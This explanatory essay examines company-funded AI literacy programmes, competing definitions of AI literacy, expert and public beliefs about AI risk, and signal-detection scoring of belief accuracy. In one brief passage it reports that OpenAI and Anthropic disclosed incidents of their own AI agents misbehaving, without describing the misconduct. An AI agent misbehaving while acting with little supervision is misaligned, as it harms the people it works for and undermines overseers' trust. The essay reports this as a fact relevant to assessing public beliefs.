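# Industry-funded AI literacy and the accuracy of public beliefs about AI risk

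## Who funds AI literacy and what the term means

AI literacy is the knowledge and skills a person needs to use, judge and make decisions about artificial intelligence. Schools, teachers' unions and governments took up the term after students began using ChatGPT for homework in late 2022, and many of them now teach it with money, staff or lessons from companies that build chatbots. Supporters say this gets training to people who would otherwise have none, critics suspect that it mostly teaches people to like the product, and both could be right. Whether a course makes people's beliefs about AI and its risks more accurate is a separate question from whether it leaves them with beliefs that suit AI developers.

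A workshop in New York shows why it is hard to separate who funds AI literacy from what the term means. In the summer of 2025, about 200 of the city's teachers went to their union's headquarters in Manhattan to learn about AI chatbots from Microsoft representatives. Natasha Singer, a New York Times reporter, attended, and The Next Web's *How Google, Microsoft and OpenAI came to shape what US children learn* summarises the account in her book *Coding Kids* (2026). The presenters showed an explainer video built around Minecraft, a game Microsoft owns. Singer's original newspaper report, which the Emirati newspaper Aletihad reprinted, adds that the teachers then tried Khanmigo, an AI tool for schools that Microsoft has supported, before moving on to Copilot, Microsoft's own chatbot. They practised writing emails and lesson plans. The next day, the American Federation of Teachers announced a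 national training academy with $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic.

The afternoon reminded Singer of the drug-company seminars for doctors that she had covered years before. "Industry funds what helps industry," Adriane Fugh-Berman, a Georgetown pharmacology professor who studies the drug companies' influence on medicine, told her. The comparison gives a reason for suspicion, but it does not show that anyone in the hall learned something false. A teacher who found she could draft a letter to parents in two minutes learned something true and useful, but she may still have formed wrong beliefs about how often Copilot makes mistakes or how carefully Microsoft tests a model before releasing it.

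A sponsored programme is teaching or public consultation about AI that is funded, wholly or partly, by a company that develops or sells AI. The workshop was one such programme. The number of others and their combined size depend partly on what counts as AI literacy.

### Using AI and asking who is behind it

AI literacy has a functional part and a critical part. Functional literacy means using AI tools well, which includes writing clear prompts, spotting invented references and keeping private data out of the chat window. Critical literacy means understanding who builds AI, who benefits from it, whom it harms and how society governs it.

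Functional teaching can cover AI's faults and risks. *Schools are starting to teach AI literacy* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, describes a training day in Charleston, South Carolina, at which the instructor asked an AI tool for a map of the world and got one with Mali spelled "Mail" and Egypt labelled "Sopth". She recommended the exercise to any teacher whose pupils trust chatbots too much. The district's course for students teaches them to verify facts and warns them that AI companies may store what they type. These lessons are all about using the tool. The critical part of AI literacy looks more like the weekly class that Alicia Streight, a maths teacher in Oakland, California, gives on inventions in her pupils' lives, from TikTok to ChatGPT. According to The Next Web, her pupils ask who built the thing, who profits from it and how it will affect them in ten years.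 Some educators call this technology civics.

The companies tend to mean the functional part, and sometimes only a small part of it. Singer said in a radio interview, Fresh Air's *Understanding the tech giants' oversized influence in American schools* (2026), that when she asks them what AI literacy is, they sometimes answer that it is learning to use their particular chatbot. Educators have moved towards a broader definition. Rebecca Winthrop, who directs the Center for Universal Education at the Brookings Institution, told the Associated Press that good AI literacy "includes knowing when not to use it".

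Lawmakers and international bodies have also written definitions, and these differ more than their shared vocabulary suggests. The narrowest is in the U.S. Senate's *LIFT AI Act* (2026), which Senators Adam Schiff and Mike Rounds introduced in April 2026. The bill would fund AI teaching materials and teacher training for schools through the National Science Foundation. It defines a literate pupil as one who can use AI effectively, "critically interpret outputs", solve problems "in an AI-enabled world" and "mitigate potential risks". The news site 404 Media, in *OpenAI, Google, and Microsoft Back Bill to Fund 'AI Literacy' in Schools*, took this to define AI literacy simply as using AI. That is a little unfair, since checking an output takes judgement, but the definition applies that judgement only to outputs and does not mention the firm that made the model. The risks are most naturally read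 as ones pupils can reduce through their own behaviour. The bill's preamble gives its aims as an "AI-ready workforce" and continued American leadership over "strategic adversaries". The House Science Committee's *H.R. 5584, LIFT AI Act* (2026) lists the companion bill as having passed the full committee.

European law defines AI literacy more broadly but requires less. The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines it as the skills, knowledge and understanding that let people deploy AI systems in an informed way and become aware of "the opportunities and risks of AI and possible harm it can cause". The definition, which Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces from the current text, covers providers (who develop AI systems), deployers (organisations that use them) and "affected persons". One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory notes that precede the articles, includes enabling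 "democratic control" as a purpose of AI literacy.

Article 4 of the Act sets out companies' duty on AI literacy, which legislators weakened in 2026. Springlex's *Article 4 AI literacy* gives the 2024 wording, which required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and others operating AI systems on their behalf. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments, replaced this with a duty to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy" in the same people, and added that no firm has to guarantee any particular level in any individual. The legislators said they made the change because of the cost of compliance, especially for smaller firms. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into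 force today* (2026). Neither version requires companies to teach the affected persons mentioned in the Act's definition of AI literacy, such as a loan applicant rejected by an AI system.

The third definition comes from the AI Literacy Framework for primary and secondary schools, which the European Commission and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, published in final form in June 2026. It describes the knowledge, skills and attitudes that let pupils use AI, create with it, direct it and influence how it develops, while "critically evaluating its benefits, risks, and ethical implications", in the words of Digital Watch's *EU and OECD launch AI literacy framework for schools*. The framework covers ethics throughout instead of in a separate chapter, with topics including accountability, intellectual property and environmental impact, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's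 *AILit Framework*. This leaves more room for critical literacy than the American bill does. The framework will matter in practice because it feeds into the AI literacy part of PISA 2029, the OECD's international test of fifteen-year-olds, and because the recitals of the Digital Omnibus name it as a guide for governments.

Rowe (2026) notes in *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* that the OECD and the European Commission wrote the AI literacy framework with support from CodeAI. CodeAI is the new name of Code.org, an American nonprofit that Google and Microsoft have helped to fund. So an industry-backed body helped to draft the definition that leaves the most room for hard questions about developers, which counts against the simplest version of the critics' case. Oddly, though, the Commission's *New AI Literacy Framework helps schools prepare learners* refers to the "future-ready attitudes"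 that people need to thrive in a world influenced by AI. Attitudes can't be true or false, and a pupil who understands the technology well but would prefer less of it might score badly on readiness, depending on how a teacher or test designer interprets the phrase.

### The programmes and the sums

Sponsored programmes in the United States grew quickly after April 2025, when the White House issued an executive order urging schools to teach AI in every subject, from kindergarten to the final year. The White House then asked companies to pledge money, technology and teacher training. Gecker (2025) reports in *Why OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic are funding millions in teacher training* that more than 100 companies had signed by October. They included Adobe, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM and Meta. Singer told Fresh Air that very few of the signers were educational organisations.

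Some companies pledge to reach a number of people rather than to give a sum of money. Scale AI, which supplies data and services to AI developers, promised to help train 1,000 teachers and equip 500,000 students by 2029. In October 2026, Scale AI's *Developed with UMSL and Lindbergh Schools* announced a free course for teachers that the company had built with a Missouri university and a school district. Twenty of the district's teachers had tried the course over the summer. Code.org is an older model, and taught coding before it taught AI. A few years after its launch, it listed six organisations that had given at least $3 million each, including Facebook, Google and Microsoft, according to Physics Today's *Reporters examine the push for coding in school curricula*.

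| Funder or body | Stated commitment | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $4 billion | AI training, research and free AI tools for teachers and students, including Copilot for every school district and community college in Washington State | Gecker |
| Google | $1 billion | AI education and job training, including free Gemini for Education for US high schools | Gecker |
| OpenAI | Deals with individual districts | Teacher training, with ChatGPT Edu free to teachers for about a year | Fresh Air |
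| Anthropic | Online programme, 2026 | Lessons that make teachers proficient in using Claude | Fresh Air |
| Scale AI | 1,000 teachers and 500,000 students by 2029 | A 12-hour self-paced course ending in a certificate and a lesson that uses AI | Scale AI |
| CodeAI (formerly Code.org) | At least $3 million each from several technology companies | Coding lessons and campaigns; since 2026, under its new name, AI | Physics Today |

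The two large sums are a poor guide to how much teaching goes on. Microsoft's $4 billion combines training, research and gifts of its own software, and a donated licence can have a high list price but cost the giver much less. The parts that most clearly pay for people to learn something are small. Microsoft's grant to the American Federation of Teachers is $12.5 million over five years, about 0.3% of the total, and a separate grant to the National Education Association, the country's largest teachers' union, was $325,000.

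These efforts are international. *As Schools Embrace A.I. Tools, Skeptics Raise Concerns* (Singer, 2026) reports that in November 2025 Microsoft promised to provide AI tools and training to over 200,000 students and teachers in the United Arab Emirates. That month, a Kazakh financial firm said it had arranged with OpenAI to provide ChatGPT Edu to 165,000 educators in Kazakhstan. Microsoft's program includes training, but the Kazakh agreement, as announced, only supplies a product, so whether it leads to any AI literacy depends on what the schools do next.

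### Teaching, advertising and lobbying

Teaching, advertising and lobbying can be distinguished by what counts as success. Teaching works if the learner ends up knowing more, an advertisement works if she buys the product or keeps using it, and lobbying works if a law or a budget changes. By that test, free access to Gemini for every American high school is closer to a promotional sample than to a course. Some large gifts for AI in schools also fall outside the survey. The Gates Foundation is putting $400 million into AI for education, including tutoring systems (Lake, 2026, *The Gates Foundation is spending $400 million on AI in schools*), but it is a charity, and the money pays for teaching with AI rather than teaching about it.

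Support for the LIFT AI Act is lobbying. The announcement from Senator Adam Schiff's office, *Sens. Schiff, Rounds Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Bolster Artificial Intelligence Literacy* (2026), lists Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, HP, two technology trade associations and the American Federation of Teachers as endorsers. Google's government affairs executive spoke of the skills to use AI tools "responsibly and effectively", and Microsoft's spoke of skills "essential to the economy of the future". The bill would give grants to universities and nonprofits, so the companies would not receive the money directly, but a nonprofit like CodeAI could apply.

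In practice, the same campaign often does all of this at once, and this has been true since the start. In the early 1980s, Steve Jobs wanted an Apple computer in every American school, but Apple could not afford to give them away, so he lobbied Congress for a tax break on donated computers under the slogan "Kids Can't Wait". Congress declined, but California agreed, and Apple then gave a computer to nearly every school in the state. Singer, who tells the story on Fresh Air, dates the idea of "computer literacy" in schools to this episode. She thinks Jobs meant what he said about children's creativity, though he also had home computers to sell to their parents.

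Code.org repeated the pattern on a larger scale. Its founders had studied computer science at Harvard and prospered from it. In *Natasha Singer Details Tech's Grip on Public Schools* (Hendrix, 2026), Singer grants that their intentions were good, and adds that they had also watched companies compete for too few programmers and wanted to increase the supply. Their 2013 video, with Bill Gates and Mark Zuckerberg, made the case for computer science to families. The organisation then helped persuade dozens of states to pass laws promoting the subject. Children did learn to code from its lessons, but this advocacy was also a major part of its work.

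A lesson can serve the company that provides it as well as the pupil. Apple offers high schools a free advanced computer science course that teaches coding in Swift, its own language for iPhone apps. Apple benefits because pupils who take the course learn to write software for its phones.

### Why companies pay

The companies mainly argue that somebody has to do this work. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told Singer that private philanthropy does it because the public sector has failed to. He said, "It's not the way we should want public education to work," but added that it was better than nothing. Maggie Johnson, who runs Google's philanthropic arm, makes a similar argument and points to the millions of underserved students who have received free coding materials from the company.

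Teachers need more help with AI than they get from their schools. The Next Web notes that only 18% of American public school teachers told Gallup they had received formal guidance from administrators on using AI tools. Randi Weingarten, the president of the American Federation of Teachers, approached the companies herself. "There is no one else who is helping us with this," she told Gecker. Smith compares company-funded teaching with no teaching at all, but a government could also use taxes or other public spending to fund teaching that no developer pays for. His argument is strongest while schools are waiting for that money.

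Critics say the companies benefit greatly in return, first by gaining customers. Singer estimates that American public schools spend more than $30 billion a year on hardware and software, and she thinks companies stand to gain even more from pupils who keep using their products for life. Google's Chromebooks made up 59% of the mobile devices shipped to American schools in 2025. A company whose software a school already uses can easily add a chatbot to it, so newcomers such as OpenAI and Anthropic have reason to court teachers instead. Axios' *Anthropic, Google and Microsoft fight to win teachers* (2026) describes the contest as a race to become the chatbot of choice.

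Companies also gain a subtler benefit, which is influence over what schools teach. Singer gives the example of data science, which would help pupils read a scientific paper or spot a misleading statistic in the news. She argues that schools rushed into coding and largely passed over data science because no trillion-dollar company was campaigning for it. When she put this to Smith, he agreed that schools need all the new subjects. She says the sponsors of the coding campaign became less interested in paying for computer science once AI could write code, and some of the students who followed the advice to learn coding are now struggling to find work. Bryan Twarek, a vice president of the Computer Science Teachers Association, said that in other subjects "we don't have industry driving K-12 curricular or policy decisions". Amazon, Google and Microsoft are among his own association's biggest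 donors, which suggests that few organizations in the field do without industry money.

Singer gives strong evidence of the companies' motives and methods. She interviewed more than 100 people in education and the technology industry and read hundreds of school, government and corporate documents. Her work is reporting, however, and she did not measure what pupils or teachers came to believe. She says she does not know how much coding education helped the companies with hiring, since they tend to recruit from elite universities anyway. She thinks the main benefit to them was goodwill. A company can earn goodwill with either an accurate or a slanted course, so earning it does not by itself show that sponsors mislead anybody.

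## Accurate beliefs about AI risk, as distinct from favourable ones

A pollster can find out with one question whether a course has given people a more favourable view of AI companies. Finding out whether it has made their beliefs more accurate requires knowing the correct answers, and nobody has a complete set for much of what people believe about AI risk. Some claims are already settled, others will be in a few years, and some never will be because they concern what people ought to care about.

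### Facts, forecasts and values

In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each reported incidents in which their own AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, had misbehaved. The belief that no leading developer has ever reported such an incident is therefore false, whether or not the person who holds it has a favourable view of AI. A test can include that claim and mark it false.

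A belief about how much serious harm AI agents will do by 2030 is a forecast, so researchers cannot score it until that date. One measure they can use is calibration: if a person gives many events a 20% chance, about 20% of them should happen. Another is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a 20% forecast scores 0.04 if the event does not happen and 0.64 if it does.

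Whether the work that agents do justifies tolerating an occasional misbehaving one is a value judgement. Two people can agree on every fact and forecast and still answer differently without either being inaccurate. Such judgements often rest on facts, though. A parent may want chatbots out of her son's school because she thinks the company keeps everything he types. If she is mistaken, a teacher has good reason to correct that belief, but not to mark her conclusion wrong if she still wants the chatbots out.

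Opinion surveys often fail to distinguish accurate beliefs about AI risk from favourable ones. Faverio and Kikuchi (2026), in *Key Findings About How Americans View Artificial Intelligence*, report that half of American adults felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in June 2025, and 10% felt more excited than concerned. Concern and excitement are feelings, so neither can be false. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes and found researchers using "perception", "attitude", "trust" and "acceptance" interchangeably. They warn that this confuses what researchers hope the public will think with what the public does think. The same confusion could make a sponsored programme look better than it is. If pupils trust chatbots more after a course, their attitude has changed, but whether they are better informed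 depends on how far chatbots deserve that trust.

### What experts believe

Expert opinion is the most readily available standard for judging whether public beliefs about AI risk are accurate. In 2024, the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts many of the same questions (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*). It found the experts among authors and presenters at 21 conferences.

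| Answer | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the country over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| AI will mean fewer jobs overall | 39% | 64% |
| AI will mean fewer jobs for truck drivers | 62% | 33% |
| Highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
| Highly concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
| More worried about too little regulation than too much | 56% | About 60% |
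| Little or no confidence that companies will develop and use AI responsibly | 55% | 59% |

If the experts are right, Americans are too gloomy about AI's overall effect and about the total number of jobs, and too hopeful about truck-driving jobs. A course that led the public to share all of these experts' views would only partly please developers. People who took it would look forward to AI much more, but most would still worry about lax regulation and doubt that companies behave responsibly.

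A newer comparison comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate prediction records. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that 57.5% of the experts and 42.0% of the public panel surveyed in April and May 2026 expected AI to have a positive impact on the United States over 20 years. This gap is much smaller than the one Pew found, but the two surveys used different samples, so the difference does not show that the public has become more optimistic. About two-thirds of both groups expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships. Only 50.9% of the superforecasters agreed, and 69.8% of them expected a positive impact on the country, the highest share of the three groups.

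A panel of people who study AI risk was more pessimistic. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts give ratings anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their ratings. In late 2025, 272 experts assessed 24 risks over three rounds. They gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carry on as they are. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design.

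The public would probably seem too frightened of AI when compared with Pew's experts, but might not seem frightened enough when compared with the Delphi panel. The two surveys don't strictly contradict each other, since a person can expect AI to do more good than harm and still see a one-in-five chance of disaster. But the choice of panel could determine whether a reassuring course is judged to make public beliefs more accurate or less.

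The Delphi figures also depend on value judgements. The study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or an intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as global democratic collapse. Placing these harms at the same level of severity is partly a decision about what matters, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent. They describe the percentages as summaries of belief rather than "calibrated real-world frequencies". They note that earlier forecasting tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%, though one used a threshold of 800 million deaths.

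### The trouble with an expert answer key

Many AI experts work for the companies whose risks are in question, and this affects their answers. In the Pew survey, 60% of experts at universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. Experts also have a stake in AI beyond their pay, since 76% of them expected it to benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public. A machine-learning researcher and a cashier could hold the same accurate beliefs about automation and still feel very differently about it, because the researcher stands to gain from it.

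Knowledge does not explain the differences among the experts very well either. All of them met the same criteria for expertise, but 63% of the men expected AI to be good for the country, compared with 36% of the women. Pew also had no official count of AI experts to weight its sample against, so its percentages describe only the 1,013 people who replied. A different mix of men and women, or of academics and company staff, would have changed the supposedly correct answer.

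Experts also disagree widely. When Saeri and colleagues asked their panel to name three top concerns, at most 26.8% of the experts named the same risk. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth by how many experts named it and twentieth of 24 by severity. An average of such answers can be a poor guide to what any particular expert thinks.

Expert opinion also goes out of date. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares estimates of existential risk from the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026 with those from a 2023 expert survey. AI changed a great deal between the two surveys. Even over the nine months to May 2026, LEAP's experts raised their forecast of AI's importance by 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-level scale of historic technologies. An audience in 2026 could disagree with experts surveyed in 2023 because it was better informed than they were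 at the time.

These are good reasons not to treat the expert average as the truth, but people can still be right or wrong about what experts think. It is false that AI experts all dismiss catastrophe as science fiction, or that they think it nearly certain by 2030. It is also false that they think preventing the harms is mainly the user's job. The Delphi panel put the most responsibility on governments, regulators and the developers of general-purpose AI, and gave users at most a moderate share, though it rated users and the public as the most vulnerable.

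The spread of expert views can also cast doubt on a person's forecast, though less firmly. Someone who puts the chance of any AI catastrophe by 2030 at zero, or at 99%, is far from any of these panels' averages. She might have a good argument that the panels missed, but without one she is probably overconfident. For forecasts between those extremes, expert opinion gives no single number to compare them with, and a course that taught one as correct would overstate what its experts know.

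### Track records and incident reports

Past results show how accurate forecasters have been, whatever their job titles. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected predictions from 169 experts and superforecasters, and researchers have now scored the 38 of its 172 questions whose answers are known. According to *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the forecasters badly underestimated AI. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts on the subject 8.6%. Those probabilities earn Brier scores of about 0.95 and 0.84, worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would have earned.

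Forecasts of AI's progress have often been too low since then. LEAP's experts gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that OpenAI released a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. In November an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude proved another, the Riemann hypothesis. The experts clearly expected a longer wait, although the early solutions don't make their 60% forecast wrong.

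In the 2022 tournament, a sample of educated members of the public did worse than either group, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant, roughly the distance from the middle of the field to the bottom 3%. That supports giving experts' forecasts more weight than a layperson's, at least over a few years. This is much weaker evidence for trusting their forecasts of catastrophe, because the correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their views about long-run risk were all close to zero. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that nothing would change, which scores well in most years but is useless for anticipating an unprecedented disaster.

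People with pessimistic views about AI do not have a clearly better forecasting record. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 volunteers, three-quarters of whom saw more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to something as bad as extinction. They did well on most of the technical benchmarks. They were too relaxed about biological and chemical weapons, giving a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its own risk rating in that area, which it did. They also overestimated public concern, expecting about three times as many Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem as actually did. Forecasts that depend on a developer's own records can become impossible to score if the developer changes what it tracks. OpenAI removed persuasion from its risk framework during the year, so nobody could score the forecast on whether it would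 raise its rating for that category.

Incident reports avoid some of this, because they describe events that have already happened. For *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) drew on publicly reported failures to write 24 realistic scenarios about an invented chatbot called Waso. They asked eight experts to classify the failure in each scenario, then used the scenarios to survey 960 Americans. Most participants knew about failures they could see in a chatbot's answers, such as invented facts, but many were unaware of failures that begin with the developer, such as those in how it collects and uses data.

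Incident records are a sound way to check beliefs about the incidents they contain, but they omit a lot. Li and colleagues left out AI's demand for resources because it seldom shows up in a single encounter with a chatbot. A gradual concentration of power would be hard to log for the same reason. Many incidents also come to light only if the developer reports them. A rise in the count may mean that agents are behaving worse, that more people are using them or that companies have become more candid, so a course would be wrong to present the count as the level of danger.

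### Scoring accuracy and favourability separately

Even with a set of risk claims whose answers are known, researchers need a way to score people's beliefs that separates accuracy from general alarm. A person who believes every warning about AI will believe all the true ones. Psychologists who study fake news have the same problem, because a person who calls every headline fake will catch all the fake ones. Batailler, Brannon and colleagues address it in *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News* with signal detection theory, which began in research on how well people pick out a faint signal from noise.

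Applied to AI risk, the method needs two numbers. *H* is the share of true risk claims that people believe, and *F* is the share of false ones that they believe. Accuracy is then

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

and the threshold for believing a risk claim is

*c* = −(*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)) / 2.

The function *z* converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so that *z*(0.50) is 0, *z*(0.70) is 0.52 and *z*(0.40) is −0.25. *d′* (pronounced "d-prime") is the distance between two overlapping bell curves, one for how plausible the true claims seem to a person and one for how plausible the false ones seem. A *d′* of 0 means that she can't tell true claims from false ones, and if she believed 99% of the true claims and 1% of the false ones it would be 4.65. *c* is how plausible a claim has to seem before she accepts it. A negative *c* means that she accepts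 risk claims readily, and a positive one that she tends to reject them. Developers generally gain when people reject such claims, so a rise in *c* favours them.

Suppose a class takes a test with 20 true claims about AI risk and 20 false ones. Before the course, the pupils believe 70% of the true claims and 50% of the false ones. Afterwards they believe 60% and 40%. *d′* barely changes, from 0.52 to 0.51, but *c* rises from −0.26 to 0. The average pupil's belief in risk has fallen without becoming more accurate. She believes two fewer true claims and two fewer false ones, so she still gives 24 right answers out of 40.

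A sponsor could truthfully report this as a success. If the test had contained only the false claims, correct answers would have risen from 10 in 20 to 12 in 20, and the course would seem to have corrected people's misconceptions. A critic who tested only the true claims would see a fall from 14 to 12 and accuse the sponsor of using the course to hide dangers. Batailler and colleagues point out that hit rates alone mix up two different things. The remedy is to test true and false claims together.

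A course can also make people's beliefs both more accurate and more favourable. Suppose a class starts out believing 80% of the true risk claims and 70% of the false ones. The course explains which claims are false and leaves the real risks alone, so *H* stays at 0.80 and *F* drops to 0.30. Accuracy rises steeply and so does *c*, which would please a developer. A third course might make beliefs more accurate but less favourable by teaching pupils about real risks they had never heard of.

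| Invented course | *H* | *F* | *d′* (accuracy) | *c* (favourability) | Right answers out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reassures people generally | 0.70 to 0.60 | 0.50 to 0.40 | 0.52 to 0.51 | −0.26 to 0 | 24 to 24 |
| Corrects exaggerated fears | 0.80 to 0.80 | 0.70 to 0.30 | 0.32 to 1.37 | −0.68 to −0.16 | 22 to 30 |
| Teaches overlooked risks | 0.70 to 0.85 | 0.50 to 0.50 | 0.52 to 1.04 | −0.26 to −0.52 | 24 to 27 |

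So a rise in *c* does not prove that a course has misled anyone, and zero is not the ideal value. If missing a real danger is worse than worrying about an imaginary one, it makes sense to believe warnings fairly readily, as people do with smoke alarms. How readily depends on how bad someone considers each kind of mistake, which is again a question of values.

Students might leave a class more sceptical of everything they hear about AI, including the advertising. Their *c* for risk claims would then rise, even though they had not moved towards the industry's views. Gawronski, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem*, therefore distinguish a person's overall threshold from "myside bias", a tendency to accept claims that fit one's own views. Similarly, in *Biased Judgment or Lack of Skill*, Schemer, Tulin and Hameleers (2026) surveyed 19,037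 people in 19 countries about Russia's war against Ukraine and scored pro-Russian and anti-Russian statements separately. People who relied on newspapers were better at telling true from false on both sides, while those who got their news through messaging apps were worse at it and more biased.

A test of AI beliefs could copy this by including true and false claims about AI's benefits as well as its risks. If a course makes people more sceptical of claims about dangers and less sceptical of claims about benefits, it has biased them in the industry's favour. The test would also have to account for risk claims that suit developers. For example, a company might be happy for people to believe that most harm from AI comes from careless users.

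How often real courses could resemble the table's second row depends on what people believe when they start. Americans' fears about total job losses look exaggerated compared with the views of Pew's experts. But fear alone is weak evidence of error, and Li and colleagues cite a survey in which people who knew more about ChatGPT saw greater risks in it. In other respects, the public seems to underestimate AI. In spring 2026, LEAP asked its panels to predict the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that AI could finish with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The public's median answer was 3 hours. An Anthropic model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed.

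The same person may therefore fear one risk too much and another too little, and a single score would average out these errors. It would help to calculate *d′* separately for user-side and developer-side risks. User-side risks, such as trusting an invented reference, are those that users are asked to manage themselves. Developer-side risks, such as releasing a model before it is safe, depend on what companies do. The people Li and colleagues surveyed would probably score well on user-side risks and poorly on developer-side risks. A course could greatly improve the first score without changing the second.

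## The deficit model: does more knowledge bring more support?

People who pay for teaching about a new technology often hope that those who understand it will also support it. Researchers call the belief behind this hope the deficit model, because it attributes public distrust to a lack of knowledge. According to the model, teaching will provide the missing knowledge and so raise support.

If more knowledge brings more support, as the deficit model holds, a company that sponsors AI courses will rarely have to choose between promoting accurate beliefs and favourable ones, because good teaching will produce both. Researchers have been testing the model since the 1980s, mostly on older technologies such as nuclear power and genetic engineering, and have found only partial support for it.

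### The Bodmer report

British critics of the deficit model have often targeted the Royal Society's *The Public Understanding of Science* (1985), usually called the Bodmer report after the geneticist Walter Bodmer, who chaired the group that wrote it. In a retrospective 35 years later, also titled *The Public Understanding of Science*, Miller, Bauer and colleagues recall that British scientists felt under attack while Margaret Thatcher was prime minister. Bodmer's group wrote that "hostility, or even indifference" to science weakened the nation's industry. They told scientists to treat communicating with the public as a duty and urged companies to explain the science behind their work.

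The group had some evidence that knowledge and support go together. In a 1982 American survey, 90% of the "attentive" public, the people most interested in science and most knowledgeable about it, thought research had done more good than harm, compared with 66% of the least attentive. The attentive group was also about four times as likely to want more money for space exploration. But the pollsters had sorted people by interest and knowledge together, so nobody could tell which of the two mattered. Someone who enjoys reading about space will know more about it and will probably also want the government to spend more on exploring it.

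Bodmer's group was more careful than critics of the deficit model might suggest. They wrote that wider understanding "will not automatically lead to a consensus about the best answer", only to better-informed decisions. They complained that people wanted new drugs and infertility treatments while opposing the animal experiments and embryo research behind them, but left society to decide whether the ends justified the means. They also noticed that hardly any existing surveys measured understanding of science, since almost every one measured feelings about it, and they asked for research on public understanding.

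### What the public knows

By 1988 researchers in the United States and Britain had put together a science quiz, and pollsters have used versions of it ever since. Its questions include whether antibiotics kill viruses and whether all radioactivity is man-made. Results from this kind of test support the claim that the public knows little fairly well. Jon Miller, one of the American researchers behind the quiz, had already classed most adults in the United States as scientifically illiterate, as Simis, Madden and colleagues (2016) recount in *The lure of rationality*.

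The quiz covers only part of what Miller meant by scientific literacy, however. He also included an understanding of how science and technology affect society, which surveys have rarely measured, according to *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (Allum, Sturgis and colleagues, 2008). A person could get every question right without knowing who inspects a nuclear plant or what happens when it fails an inspection. AI courses have a similar gap when they teach pupils to use a chatbot but leave out the company that made it.

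### A small correlation

Even if most people know little science, that may not be why they distrust it. *The relationship between knowledge and attitudes in the public understanding of science* (Evans and Durant, 1995) compared what more than 2,000 British people knew about science with how far they supported it. Those who knew more were slightly more favourable to science in general but less supportive of human embryo research. That makes sense if the objection is moral. A nurse who believes that an embryo has a right to life may know exactly what researchers do with one, and object for that reason.

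Evans and Durant also found that the attitudes of better-informed people were more consistent with one another. Knowledge may therefore help people work out what they think, whichever side they take. Allum and colleagues cite an earlier British study that fits this idea, in which people who knew a lot about agricultural biotechnology tended to be strongly for or strongly against it.

Allum and colleagues then pooled 193 national surveys from 40 countries, carried out between 1989 and 2004. They used the raw data because journals tend to favour positive results, which can make a link look stronger than it is. In each survey they estimated how attitudes varied with knowledge among people of the same age, sex and education. Across the surveys, a person whose knowledge was one standard deviation above the mean had, on average, an attitude only 0.08 standard deviations more favourable. If knowledge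 and attitudes both follow a bell curve, someone who knows more than 84% of the population would be more favourable than about 53% of it.

The average hides large differences between topics. The table shows the expected effect for each combination of knowledge and attitude, calculated by adding the coefficients from Allum and colleagues' fuller statistical model.

| Attitude towards | Effect of textbook science knowledge | Effect of knowledge of biology and genetics |
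|---|---|---|
| Science in general | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear power | 0.12 | No surveys |
| Genetic medicine | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Genetically modified food | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Environmental science | −0.03 | 0.12 |

The figures for nuclear power and genetic medicine do not differ reliably from the 0.14 for science in general, but those for genetically modified food and environmental science do. Textbook knowledge barely predicts opinions of genetically modified food, and knowledge of genes predicts them slightly better. Allum and colleagues describe this as restoring the link to about its usual strength, though the figure for knowledge of genes is 0.07, half the 0.14 for science in general.

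The slightly negative figure for environmental science shows why a favourable attitude is a poor measure of an accurate one. One question behind it asked whether science would fix environmental problems without people having to change their lives much, and agreeing presumably counted as a favourable attitude to science. A well-informed person might disagree because she knew how hard the problems were, and her better judgement would then have counted as lower support.

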